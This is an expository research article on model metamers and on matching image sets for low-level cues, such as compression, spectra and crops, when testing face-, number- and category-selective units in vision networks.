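Jenelle Feather and others introduced model metamers, which are metamers for a network, in 2019. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them in four steps:

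1. They showed a network a natural image and recorded the activations at one stage.
2. They started a new image from random noise.
3. They adjusted its pixels again and again, with the network's weights fixed, to bring its activations closer to the recorded ones.
4. They kept the result only if the activations matched far better than those of two random natural images, and the network gave both images the same label.

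Two images that match at one stage of a network also match at every later stage, because the later stages depend only on that stage's output. The images may still differ at earlier stages.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original images, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with depth, and was close to chance at the latest stages of standard networks. Many of the images from those stages looked like noise, although the network still classified them correctly. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on stylised pictures to reduce texture bias didn't help. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

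Two images can look almost entirely different to a person and still produce nearly the same activations in a late layer. If faces and houses differ only in ways that the network discards before the unit being tested, the difference can't confound the experiment, and matching the images on it would alter them needlessly.

However, images matched for one network may differ for another. Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, which means that much of what a network is invariant to is specific to that network.

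### Why matching has to stop somewhere

We could follow the approach of model metamers and make the faces and houses equal in everything an early layer represents. We would then not have to choose statistics, but there would be nothing left to test.

Suppose a picture has two pixels and a layer outputs their sum and their difference. If the sum is 7 and the difference is 1, the pixels must be 4 and 3. Each pair of outputs corresponds to exactly one picture. If the same pairs of outputs occur equally often for two sets of pictures, the sets must contain the same pictures, so one can't consist of faces and the other of houses.

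In general, if a layer φ keeps all the information in an image x, we can reverse it:

φ(faces) and φ(houses) have the same distribution → faces and houses have the same distribution

Early layers in real networks keep nearly all the information in an image. The first layer of VGG16 outputs about 3.2 million numbers for an image of 150,528 numbers, and the metamers of Feather and colleagues confirm that early stages generally preserve most of what is visible.

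If every later unit depends only on a layer's activations, equal distributions of those activations produce equal distributions of responses in every later unit, even if the layer discards information. Each later unit's d' would then be 0 because of the matching, whatever the unit detects, so the result would provide no information about the unit.

So the experimenter has to match summary statistics that many different pictures share, rather than the full activations. These could be the average outputs of the 64 channels in VGG16's first layer, which constrain the picture very little. Measuring how strongly each pair of different channels responds together adds 2,016 numbers. We could go on to add statistics for larger groups of channels, separate regions of the picture and deeper layers, until only the original picture matched them all. There is no obvious point in this sequence at which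 the statistics stop being low-level and start to describe faces.

"Low-level" needs a stated cut-off that specifies the network, the layers, the summary statistics, and whether those statistics are matched for every picture or only on average. One reasonable cut-off is the size of the image region that a unit depends on. In VGG16's second layer, that region is 5 by 5 pixels, too small to contain an eye in most portraits 224 pixels wide. The object's position and gradual changes across the picture would need separate controls.

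An experimenter could report that a unit prefers faces to houses when both sets of images have the same average response in every channel of the first two layers. Another researcher who prefers a stricter cut-off can also match the sets on statistics of pairs of channels and measure d' again. If d' falls to zero, the two researchers agree about how the unit behaves and disagree only about whether the extra statistics are a confound or part of what makes an image a face.

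## How well matched were the images behind known claims about selective units?

Some networks contain units that seem to detect things nobody trained them to detect. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, reported face-selective units in a network with random weights. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, found units tuned to particular numbers of dots in a network trained only to classify objects. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found similar units in an untrained network in 2021. Lu and colleagues mapped units that preferred faces, tools or places in trained networks. The four groups controlled very different things:

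| Study | Images | Properties controlled | Selective units found | Not on the list of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | 200 grey pictures each of faces, four kinds of object and scrambled faces | Luminance, contrast, size, position, similarity between pictures | About 250 of 43,264 in the last convolutional layer | Amplitude spectrum, layout of light and dark patches, compression traces |
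| Nasr and colleagues | 336 displays of 1 to 30 dots, in three sets | Total area and density in one set, overall outline of the group in another | 3,601 of 37,632 in the last convolutional layer | Total edge length, summed strength of all spatial frequencies |
| Gwangsu Kim and colleagues | Displays of 1 to 30 dots, in three sets | Similar to those of Nasr and colleagues | Number-tuned units from the fourth layer | The same as for Nasr and colleagues |
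| Lu and colleagues | 500 pictures each of faces, tools and places | None named with the result | Smooth regions of selective units in the last layer | Colour, texture, background, compression and camera traces |

### Faces in a network that has learned nothing

Baek and colleagues drew all of AlexNet's filter weights at random and showed the network faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, all on phase-scrambled backgrounds. The makers of the picture set had reduced the differences between categories in luminance, contrast, size and position. Across 100 such random networks, an average of 250 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to every other category. Their average d' was similar to that of face neurons in monkeys. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, an earlier conference abstract by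 Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), describes such units in a comparison of faces with 15 other categories.

In two follow-up tests, the units responded no more to scrambled faces or to texforms of faces than to other objects. Texforms keep a picture's texture and rough layout, so neither skin texture nor a round blob in the middle is likely to explain the response to intact faces. The network was untrained, so every picture was unfamiliar to it, and the objection that unfamiliar pictures may disrupt a network has little force here.

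The units also responded more strongly to faces than to non-faces when the faces came from new sources, including computer-generated ones. This rules out quirks of the original face photographs as the cause of the stronger response, but the new faces, like the originals, had two dark eyes above paler cheeks. To find which patterns the units responded to most, Baek and colleagues showed the network thousands of bright and dark blobs at random positions and summed them, weighting each by the response it caused. The results looked roughly like faces.

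An arrangement of light and dark patches might therefore be enough to activate such a unit. The unit could count as a crude face detector, or as a detector of a pattern that faces happen to have. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need images of other things with the same arrangement, such as electrical sockets, but the set of hands, horns, flowers and chairs contains few of them.

### Why random weights make selectivity ambiguous

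Suppose a unit multiplies each pixel by a random weight and adds up the products. The gap between its average responses to faces and to chairs is then

gap = Σ wᵢ · (average faceᵢ − average chairᵢ)

where i runs over the pixels. If the two average pictures differ anywhere, the gap will almost never be exactly zero. About half the units will prefer faces and half will prefer chairs, and a few will have a large gap by luck.

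An experimenter who searches many units will find some with a high d' for faces, even if nothing in the network favours faces. For example, if the d' values of 43,264 units follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 270 units have a d' above 0.5. With 200 pictures per category, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so most of the spread in this example would come from real differences between the pictures.

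These figures are invented, and one random filter is probably too simple an explanation. Baek and colleagues found hardly any face-selective units in the first two layers and many more from the third layer on, so several rounds of filtering and rectifying seem to matter.

Other results from Baek and colleagues are also consistent with image differences explaining the selectivity. They looked for units selective for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found some for 39 of them, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. A category tended to have more selective units if the network's responses to its pictures formed a tight, separate cluster (correlation 0.59). They concluded that simple, distinctive layouts produce selectivity and that faces may not be special in this respect. They also suggested that random wiring could give a young animal a crude face detector, which experience then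 refines.

Both readings rest on the fact that faces differ from the other pictures in a way that random filters can pick up. They differ on whether responding to that difference is enough to call a unit a detector. A network with random weights can't have learned a shortcut, such as a link between faces and a compression mark, but its filters may still respond to the mark if only the faces have it.

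The results from training the network are inconclusive. The average selectivity of the face units fell after training on ImageNet, which contains faces but has no face category. It rose when the researchers added a face category, but they used face images from their own study, so the network may have partly learned those particular images.

### Regions for faces, tools and places

Lu and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs into 565 categories. In one design, they penalised differences between the weights of neighbouring units. Units with a high d' for faces, tools or places then clustered in smooth regions of the last layer. The selective units were scattered in a convolutional network and in a network with local connections but no penalty.

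All these networks saw the same test pictures, so differences between the face and place pictures can't by themselves explain why one design has regions and the others don't. The claim about where selective units lie is therefore fairly safe. The claim that a region is selective for faces is less safe. The faces came from a separate collection, and if its pictures had a blurred background or a compression mark, the penalty would also bring together units that respond to that.

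### Separating number from area and density

Researchers who study number perception have long worried about cues other than number, because thirty dots usually cover more area than three and lie closer together. In the first image set used by Nasr and colleagues, all the dots were about the same size. The second set kept the total area of the dots and the average distance between them constant. The third set mixed circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles, and kept the outline around the whole group the same for all numbers above four.

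The researchers made seven displays for each combination of number and set. They kept a unit if its response depended significantly on the number but not on the set or the interaction between the two. Each of the 3,601 units that passed had a preferred number, and its response fell off on both sides of that number, or on one side if the number was 1 or 30.

At their threshold of p < 0.01, about 376 of the 37,632 units would show an effect of number by chance, if the test's assumptions hold. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* objects that there were too few displays for so many candidate units, and that the same analysis could mistakenly find number units in an untrained network. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues later found such units in an untrained network, but took them as evidence that a sense of number can arise without learning.

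Nasr and colleagues also trained a small network to judge from their units' responses whether two displays had the same number of dots. It got 81% of new pairs right, where chance was 50%. This is good evidence that the units carry information that correlates with number. But the new displays came from the same three sets, so a cue that those sets didn't control would have worked on them too.

Requiring a unit to respond similarly in all three sets excludes many simple cues. From 1 dot to 30, total edge length grows 30-fold if dot size is constant, but only about 5.5-fold if total area is constant. A unit that measured edge length would give two different curves, and the test should reject it. An alternative explanation therefore needs a cue that increases with the number of dots in much the same way in every set.

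### Summed Fourier power

Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, describe such a cue. They took the Fourier transform of a dot display and added up the strengths of the gratings at all orientations, up to a frequency limit that depends on the size of the dots:

S = Σ |X_k|

They call this aggregate Fourier power, but it behaves like a sum of amplitudes. A sum of squared amplitudes would mostly follow the area the dots cover.

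For dots of equal contrast, S hardly depends on their size. Doubling a dot's width quadruples its area and its amplitudes at the coarsest frequencies, but the amplitudes are concentrated in a quarter as many gratings, so their sum stays about the same. Spacing also matters little, because moving a dot mostly changes phases.

The sum does rise with the number of dots, n. For displays of up to 175 dots, Paul and colleagues found roughly

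S ≈ n^0.47

This is close to a square root, as expected for dots in random positions. Their contributions to each grating partly cancel, so four dots produce about twice the amplitude of one. By this formula, S is 1 for one dot, 1.9 for four, 3.7 for sixteen and 4.9 for thirty. Triangles have a larger S than circles, and most stars have a smaller one. The relation fails when dots almost touch.

Paul and colleagues did not analyse the displays used by Nasr and colleagues. The first two sets of those displays, with separate circles of one size or of constant total area, seem to be the kind for which the relation holds.

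A unit that responds only to S can look like a number detector. Suppose one unit outputs S, another outputs ReLU(S − 2), and a third combines them:

response = ReLU(S − 2 · ReLU(S − 2))

The third unit gives 1.0 for one dot, 1.9 for four, 0.3 for sixteen and 0 for thirty. An experimenter would report that the unit is tuned to four dots, and changing the size or spacing of the dots would hardly affect its response. Paul and colleagues describe a similar origin for the number units of Gwangsu Kim and colleagues. In their account, the responses of units in the third layer rise or fall steadily with the number of dots, and units in the fourth layer combine those responses with different weights.

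### How strong is the Fourier explanation?

Paul and colleagues tested their idea on brain scans of 11 people. In early visual areas, responses rose steadily with the number of dots, and S predicted them better than number did. In later areas that respond most strongly to particular numbers, number predicted responses better than S did. Both differences were statistically reliable but small, about 0.5 and 1 percentage points of the variation in responses.

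The evidence for networks is thinner, because Paul and colleagues did not run any. They took 16 published response curves, eight from the untrained network of Gwangsu Kim and colleagues and eight from an older network that had learned to encode dot displays. The curves followed S more closely than the logarithm of number, but a simple quadratic curve fitted them just as well, so another cue that rises quickly at first and then more slowly might fit too. All 16 curves came from units whose responses change steadily with number, so the comparison left out the tuned units, which researchers call number detectors.

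Paul and colleagues showed that S in the first section's equation differs between displays with different numbers of dots, and made it plausible that some units respond to S. They did not measure how much of a unit's tuning remains when S is equal across displays.

Nasr and colleagues presented evidence against any explanation in which number units combine inputs from units whose responses steadily rise or fall with number. Only 0.5% of the units in their final layer responded this way. When they silenced such units in the last three layers, the tuned units changed little, and accuracy in the matching task fell only from 81% to 77%. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* attributes this weighted-sum explanation to both number studies, but Nasr and colleagues argued against it. Their test doesn't exclude a contribution from earlier layers, which they did not examine, as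 Paul and colleagues point out.

Paul and colleagues also don't think that S discredits number detectors. A visual system has to estimate number from something, and S would be a convenient starting point because it gives a fair estimate once corrected for contrast and for the bend in the curve. On their view, a unit that gets its information from S may still represent number, and would be wrong only on displays where S doesn't track number.

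Such displays are easy to make because S is proportional to the contrast of the dots. Sixteen dots at half contrast have an S of about 1.8, close to that of four dots at full contrast. A unit that follows number should respond to the pale dots as it does to sixteen full-contrast dots, and a unit that follows S should respond as it does to four, unless earlier layers have already evened out the contrast. Blurring the dots or varying their shapes would test this further.

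S alone clearly doesn't explain how many items people perceive. Connecting pairs of dots with bars makes a display seem to contain fewer items, even though it raises S. Early vision still seems to be involved. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (2025) reports that after people had adapted to a higher number of dots, responses in early visual areas, beginning with primary visual cortex, rose less steeply with number.

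Other researchers measure the effects of rival cues instead of trying to equate them all. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave people and deep networks the same comparison task, using displays that let them estimate how much each non-numerical feature contributed. This approach suits number well because no set of displays can hold area, edge length, density and dot size all constant while number varies.

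Photographs are a harder test than dots on a plain background. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) found that a trained AlexNet encoded the number of objects in real scenes differently from an untrained one. The suggested reason is that a network must first learn to separate objects from their background. If so, the number units found in untrained networks may depend partly on displays where the objects are already separated from the background.

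Human vision is also sensitive to the cue in this dispute. The cue affects early visual cortex, and SHINE's full spectrum match would equate it across images. Number researchers controlled area, density and outline because these were the alternative explanations they had in mind. Careful controls can therefore leave a useful cue uncontrolled, but this case provides no evidence that networks use cues that human vision does not.

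Baek, Nasr, Lu, Paul and their colleagues did not re-test selective units with model-matched images. The unmatched cues in their displays make other explanations possible but do not prove them.

### What two categories leave undetermined

Even with perfectly matched images, a brain region that prefers faces to chairs might be responding to faces, to anything alive, or to anything that matters in dealing with other people. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* that comparing a few categories can't reveal what a region is tuned to, however well the comparison works.

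Brain scans of three people who had seen pictures of 720 concepts illustrate this. In a face-selective region, nine face concepts produced a much larger average response than nine object concepts, as in the classic experiments. But when the researchers ranked all 720 concepts by response, the responses declined gradually, with no sharp drop between faces and the rest. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included animals and body parts as well as faces.

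The ranking is less decisive than it may look, because animals have faces and a detector that responds to anything roughly face-like would also rank them highly. A brain scan also averages over many neurons, which could make sharp preferences look gradual. The result for body parts is harder to explain away. Ritchie and colleagues accept that category effects are robust and easy to replicate, but they dispute what the effects mean. They propose that the region represents whatever is useful for social behaviour.

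That proposal is hard to apply to a network that only classifies pictures, but the complaint about sampling still applies. Ritchie and colleagues say that several network studies reuse the same narrow comparisons, and so confirm the familiar view without testing it. In the study by Baek and colleagues, a unit counted as a face unit only if it responded more strongly to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. Adding cats or clocks could have reduced the number of face units without any change in the network.

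Undersampling and confounds need different remedies. Showing how a unit responds to cats requires testing it on cats, however closely the faces and chairs are matched. But adding cats would not remove the confound if only the faces had come from a different camera.

### Images that vary one thing at a time

In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) start from a related criticism of benchmarks that compare networks with brains. These benchmarks usually use natural photographs, in which shape and texture are correlated, so a network that relies on texture may predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. They cite earlier work in which a popular benchmark's scores for two visual areas depended largely on the pictures' backgrounds.

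Their toolbox contains 30 sets of images based on findings from psychology, each designed to test a particular hypothesis. One set flips the top part of each object left to right, which changes its overall shape but leaves most local details intact. People find these objects much harder to recognise, while networks typically do about as well as before. Another set compares partly hidden shapes with shapes that have a notch cut out, so that the visible features are nearly the same.

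Experimenters can redraw the images with a different size, background colour or line colour to check whether a unit's preference persists through changes that should not matter. Because a program draws most of the images, both sets in a comparison can also have the same file format and processing, which is hard to achieve with photographs from different websites.

Experimenters who use the toolbox still have to think about the network. Biscione and colleagues chose the 30 findings because they matter for human vision, so the sets do not target compression marks or the alignment of objects with a transformer's patches. The three testing methods are comparing activations between images, training a decoder on those activations, and recording how the network classifies unfamiliar images. An experimenter interested in one unit would have to compute d' separately. Biscione and colleagues tried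 nine of the sets on 15 networks, but caution that these trials were not meant as a strong test of how well the networks model human vision.

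## How can images be matched for a network, and when does matching remove too much?

If an experimenter suspects that a unit prefers faces only because of a compression mark, the two image sets can be matched on that mark and on other low-level statistics in six steps:

1. Start from high-quality originals for both sets.
2. Crop, resize and save every picture in the same way.
3. Train simple classifiers to tell the sets apart from low-level statistics alone.
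4. Select or generate pictures until those classifiers fail.
5. If a cue remains, make versions of both categories with and without it.
6. Measure the unit's selectivity again on new pictures.

In the closest precedent, Grommelt and colleagues corrected the GenImage dataset to train fairer detectors of AI-generated images, but they did not study single units.

### Originals, crops and sizes

High-quality originals matter because most later corrections can only remove information. For one of its tests, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* used a collection whose real and artificial pictures were both in raw format, so no detector could succeed by using JPEG artifacts. If one set exists only as JPEGs, the experimenter can compress the other set to match. Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs saved at JPEG quality 96, then saved the uncompressed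 artificial pictures at the same quality.

They handled size in a similar way. The artificial pictures were 512 pixels wide, so they kept only photographs measuring 450 to 550 pixels on each side. They cut a 450-pixel square from the centre of every picture and shrank it to 224 pixels, so every picture shrank by the same factor. Resizing whole photographs to a 224-pixel square would have shrunk the larger ones more, and the oblong ones more in one direction than in the other.

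The same resizing command can enlarge one set of pictures and shrink another if their original sizes differ. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a score meant to separate artificial pictures from real ones. They ran it on pictures at their original size and on pictures resized so that the shorter side was 512 pixels. In the GenImage dataset, pictures from the generator BigGAN are 128 pixels wide and those from Midjourney are 1,024, so this resizing enlarges the first and shrinks the second. For BigGAN, the score ranked a random artificial picture correctly against a random real one 91% of the time with resizing and 53% without it, where guessing would give 50%. For Midjourney, the score did better without resizing, at 99% against 83%.

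Zhou and Wang recommend reporting both results when two reasonable procedures disagree. This is good advice for d' as well.

### Saving again at high quality

If the houses exist only as JPEGs of quality 75, saving them again at quality 95 doesn't make them equivalent to faces saved only at 95. The wave pattern from the earlier compression example has a step size of 20 at quality 75 and 4 at quality 95. The first save rounds a coefficient of 27 to 20. The second leaves it at 20, which is a multiple of 4, whereas saving only at 95 would have rounded 27 to 28. For this wave pattern, the re-saved houses therefore contain only multiples of 20, a fifth of the values that quality 95 allows. *Double JPEG Compression Detection by Exploring the Correlations in DCT Domain* (2018) mentions such regularities as a known sign of double compression.

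Lowering the quality of the better set works more reliably. If we save the faces again at quality 75, their 28 is divided by 20 to give 1.4, which rounds to 1. Multiplying by 20 again gives 20, the same value as in the houses. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) explains that strong later compression usually damages the traces of earlier compression. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) reports preliminary evidence of the same effect in JPEG AI, a newer format based on neural networks.

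The match is seldom perfect, since a few coefficients near a rounding boundary can still come out differently. If someone crops or resizes the pictures between the two saves, the old blocks may no longer line up with the new ones, and more of the earlier trace can remain. Saving every picture at a random quality doesn't fully match the two sets either. Grommelt and colleagues point out that this only makes their quality ranges overlap more, and that pictures from one set have still been compressed one more time than pictures from the other.

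### Classifiers that search for leftover differences

After processing, the experimenter can use classifiers to look for differences that nobody thought of. They should receive only low-level statistics, such as these:

- **Pixel statistics:** the mean, spread and skew of each colour channel, and the average colour of the outermost rows and of the top and bottom halves.
- **Cosine coefficients:** the average size of each of the 64 coefficients over all 8-by-8 blocks, and how often they fall near multiples of common step sizes.
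- **Early-layer activations:** the average response of every channel in the network's first layer or two.

A linear classifier is then trained on half the pictures and tested on the other half. If it succeeds, its weights give a rough indication of which statistics differ. Adding the square of each statistic helps, because a classifier that uses only the plain values would miss a set in which half the pictures are sharp and half are blurred, but the average sharpness is normal.

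The test needs many pictures. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, its accuracy depends on the d' between the two sets of scores:

accuracy = Φ(d' / 2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An accuracy of 58% corresponds to a d' of about 0.4, and a unit that measured only this leftover cue would have the same d' for faces. With 100 test pictures, guessing scores between about 40% and 60%, so 58% would be hard to tell from chance. With 1,000 pictures, the range narrows to between about 47% and 53%.

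The experimenter should fix the statistics and the type of classifier in advance, because a sufficiently powerful classifier could always tell faces from houses.

### Selecting and generating pictures

The simplest way to keep the classifier from distinguishing faces from houses is to start with more pictures than necessary and select a subset. For every picture, the classifier estimates the probability that it is a face. We can pair a face that scores 0.70 with a house that scores 0.68, and drop the faces at 0.98 because no house scores close to that. Then we train a new classifier on the remaining pictures, because the first may not have used a weaker cue. The remaining faces will be unusually house-like in their statistics, so a result from them may not hold for ordinary portraits.

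Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, selected their pictures by hand. They removed photographs of pets on large green lawns because nearly all of them showed dogs, so people could have answered from the colour alone.

*What Makes a Face Look Like a Hat* (2024) describes an algorithm that selects pictures by their similarity in the layers of two networks. It builds triplets of a reference picture and two others, with chosen degrees of low-level and high-level similarity. It was designed to study how people make visual choices, but the same approach could find a face and a house that produce similar activations in early layers.

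Image generators can also produce matched images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* describes generating variants of each real picture, which keeps the content of the real and generated sets closely matched. For a contrast design, a program could remove the face from a photograph and keep the rest, as Golbari and colleagues did to study brain responses. The edited picture would carry the generator's artifacts, so the unedited one should pass through the same generator.

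### Crossing a cue with the category

Some cues remain after images are selected, or are easier to measure than to remove. These cues can be crossed with category by testing every combination of the two. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used image sets that separate an object's shape from its category, which usually go together. It found that networks encode category independently of shape, most strongly in the final fully connected layer.

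The following numbers are invented. A unit responds with an average of 2.0 to faces saved at quality 95 and 1.2 to houses saved at quality 75. The standard deviation is 0.8 in both sets, so d' is (2.0 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1.0. The experimenter returns to the uncompressed originals, saves every picture at both qualities, and measures the unit again:

| | Quality 95 | Quality 75 | Effect of compression |
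|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Houses | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Effect of category | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

At either compression quality, faces produce a response 0.3 higher than houses do. Category therefore accounts for 0.3 of the original gap of 0.8, and compression accounts for the other 0.5. If the standard deviation is still 0.8 within each group, d' for category is 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38.

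We should compute d' separately at each quality and then average the two values, because mixing the qualities would add the effect of compression to the spread and lower d' to about 0.36. We also need enough pictures. With 200 per category, the gap of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.08 at each quality, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20, the standard error would be about 0.25, and we couldn't tell whether the unit prefers faces.

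A confound can also hide or reverse selectivity. If the faces had been saved at 75 and the houses at 95, the averages would have been 1.5 for faces and 1.7 for houses, and the unit would have appeared selective for houses.

Suppose the houses in the table exist only at quality 75, and the experimenter fills the missing cell by saving them again at 95. The lost detail does not come back, so the unit still responds with 1.2. The experimenter would then measure a gap of 0.8 between faces and houses at "quality 95" and attribute all of it to category. Saving the faces at 75 instead would give the correct gap of 0.3.

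The two effects are not always additive. If the houses at quality 95 had averaged 2.0, the unit would have responded more to faces than to houses only among the heavily compressed pictures. No single number would then describe its selectivity for faces, so the experimenter should report d' at each quality.

Crossing cues with category soon requires many versions of each picture, and two levels each of compression, sharpening and border treatment already make eight. Crossing camera with category means photographing both categories with both cameras. Other cues are part of the object, and a house given the texture of skin would no longer look like a normal house.

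### Measuring selectivity on new pictures

Researchers often find selective units by searching through thousands, so the highest d' values are partly due to luck. If 1,000 units had no preference at all and each were tested on 50 faces and 50 houses, sampling error would give their d' values a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the highest would typically be about 0.65. That unit's expected d' on new pictures would be 0. If the new pictures were also the first matched ones, the experimenter might wrongly attribute the drop to matching.

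A fair comparison therefore uses matched and unmatched versions of the same new pictures, neither of which was used to choose the units. The classifiers from step 3 should also be run on these pictures, because matching one sample doesn't guarantee that the next will be matched.

Even a high d' on well-matched pictures doesn't show that the network needs the unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, measured by how much more a unit responds to its favourite category than to the rest. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without loss of accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Networks can evidently classify pictures with much less selective units, but this experiment doesn't show what a selective unit contributes in an ordinary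 network.

### High-low frequency detectors and over-control

Over-control means matching images on a property that is part of what the unit detects, so that its real selectivity disappears. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units whose selectivity is easy to lose this way. In InceptionV1, a convolutional network, 15 units in one fairly early layer respond where fine detail on one side meets coarse or smooth content on the other. For example, a sharp hummingbird against a blurred background activates them.

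The evidence for this description is unusually thorough. Images optimized to activate these units as strongly as possible all had fine detail on one side and coarse content on the other. The researchers also tested artificial patterns, varying the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle. The weights are consistent with this, since one group of earlier units responds to high frequencies and another to low ones, and each detector adds the two groups with opposite signs on its two sides. The researchers found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all about 30% of the way through the network.

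The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries.

A much simplified detector shows how matching can erase such a unit's selectivity:

response = ReLU(fine detail on the left − fine detail on the right)

Suppose the pictures with an object boundary have a fine-detail score of 5 on the left and 1 on the right, and the pictures without one have 3 on each side. The unit responds with 4 to the first kind and 0 to the second. The total is 6 in both, so matching the total amount of fine detail changes nothing. But if the experimenter matches each half separately, every picture has 3 on each side and the unit never responds. The experimenter might then conclude that the unit had no real preference for boundaries, when the matching had removed the left-right difference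 that the unit detects.

Whether matching removes too much depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a unit detects faces, but it responds only because portraits have blurred backgrounds, the blur is a confound and matching should remove it. If the claim is that the unit detects changes in frequency, or uses them to find boundaries, the same matching removes the evidence for it.

One way to decide whether matching a statistic removes too much is to imagine that a single photographer took all the pictures with the same camera and settings and saved them in the same way. Differences in compression would disappear, so matching compression can hardly remove anything that belongs to faces. Differences in the smoothness of skin would remain, so the experimenter has to say whether smoothness counts as part of a face. Background blur is an intermediate case, because it depends on both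 the photographer's habits and the distance to the subject.

When it's unclear whether to match a statistic, it's better to match in stages and report d' after each. If d' falls from 1.5 to 1.4 once compression is matched, and to 0.2 once skin texture is matched too, readers can see that the conclusion depends on the decision to match skin texture.

### When the control pictures are unfamiliar

Matching can also reduce selectivity by making pictures unlike anything in the network's training data. Ma and Peters cite evidence that networks trained to classify pictures with one level of noise fail at other levels. That evidence concerns the network's answers, so it shows only indirectly that unfamiliar pictures disturb single units. The mechanism is easy to see in a unit with a threshold. Suppose it adds up two earlier responses and subtracts 3:

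response = ReLU(x + y − 3)

Suppose x and y are both 3 for faces, and the unit responds with 3. For houses they are both 2, and it responds with 1. The experimenter then alters all the pictures heavily, which halves every response earlier in the network, including x and y. Their sum is now 3 for faces and 2 for houses, and the unit responds with 0 to both. Its d' has disappeared, although x and y are still larger for faces and the alteration may not have equated any cue.

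If a unit's average response falls only for faces after matching, this is consistent with the loss of a cue that only faces had, while a fall for both faces and comparison images suggests a general disturbance. But the response to both could also fall if the unit responds to a cue they shared. A better check is to use control images altered just as strongly but with the cue intact.

Elsayed and colleagues provide a good example of such a control. They added adversarial perturbations to photographs and made a second version with each perturbation upside down, which kept nearly all its statistics. They tested both versions on two networks that had not been used to make the perturbations. The upright perturbations fooled these networks 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the pictures. The upside-down ones changed the networks' answers for fewer than 1.5% of the pictures, so the strength of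 the perturbation alone could not explain the errors.

For spectrum matching, we could give every face the amplitude spectrum of another face, and every house that of another house. This distorts the pictures much as ordinary matching does, but keeps the categories' difference in frequency. Suppose, in another invented example, that d' is 1.5 for the original pictures, 1.1 after this exchange and 0.4 after ordinary matching. About 0.4 of the loss would then come from the distortion and 0.7 from equating the spectra, if the distortion lowers d' equally in both procedures.

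The same alteration can disturb two sets of images differently. Zhou and Wang added random noise to real photographs and to pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, then compared DINOv2's embeddings before and after, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With very weak noise, the similarity was above 0.99 for both sets. With strong noise, it fell to 0.39 for the photographs but only to 0.65 for the generated pictures. This is a reason to select images that already match, or correct them slightly, rather than alter them heavily, and to make a separate control for each category.

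### When matching for people is enough

When an experiment compares a network with people, both have to see the same pictures. Ma and Peters argue that researchers should test networks with the carefully designed experiments they use on people. If the pictures are perceptually matched and the network still responds to a leftover cue, that response is a real difference between the network and people, and removing the cue for the network alone would hide it. Perceptual matching is enough for this comparison, but not for the further claim that a unit in the network detects faces.

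People are somewhat sensitive to the small changes that affect networks. Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations using ten networks, adding a layer that blurs pictures somewhat as the eye does. In the main test, no colour value changed by more than 32 levels out of 256. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They made more errors with these perturbations than with the same perturbations turned upside down. In another test, with changes of up to 40 levels, neither category was correct, and people chose the one favoured by the perturbation more than half the time.

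Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made the changes smaller and removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one altered to make networks classify it as a sheep, for example, and the other as a chair. They were asked which looked more like a sheep. Even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels, they agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, slightly more often than chance. A network that had not been used to make the changes agreed on 85.3%.

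If both observers compared two equally noisy impressions, these percentages would correspond to a d' of about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network, roughly a twentyfold difference. The figure for people is probably somewhat too low, because people guess when they stop paying attention.

Studies disagree about the earlier finding that people can guess a machine's labels for adversarial pictures. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* supports it, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found weak agreement, which fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and answers. It attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour. Such guesses can't easily explain the sheep and chair result, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed. So the effect seems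 real but very small, and in most experiments with people a leftover cue of this kind would hardly matter. But these perturbations were designed to fool networks, and the ordinary traces left by a camera or file format may affect a network far less.

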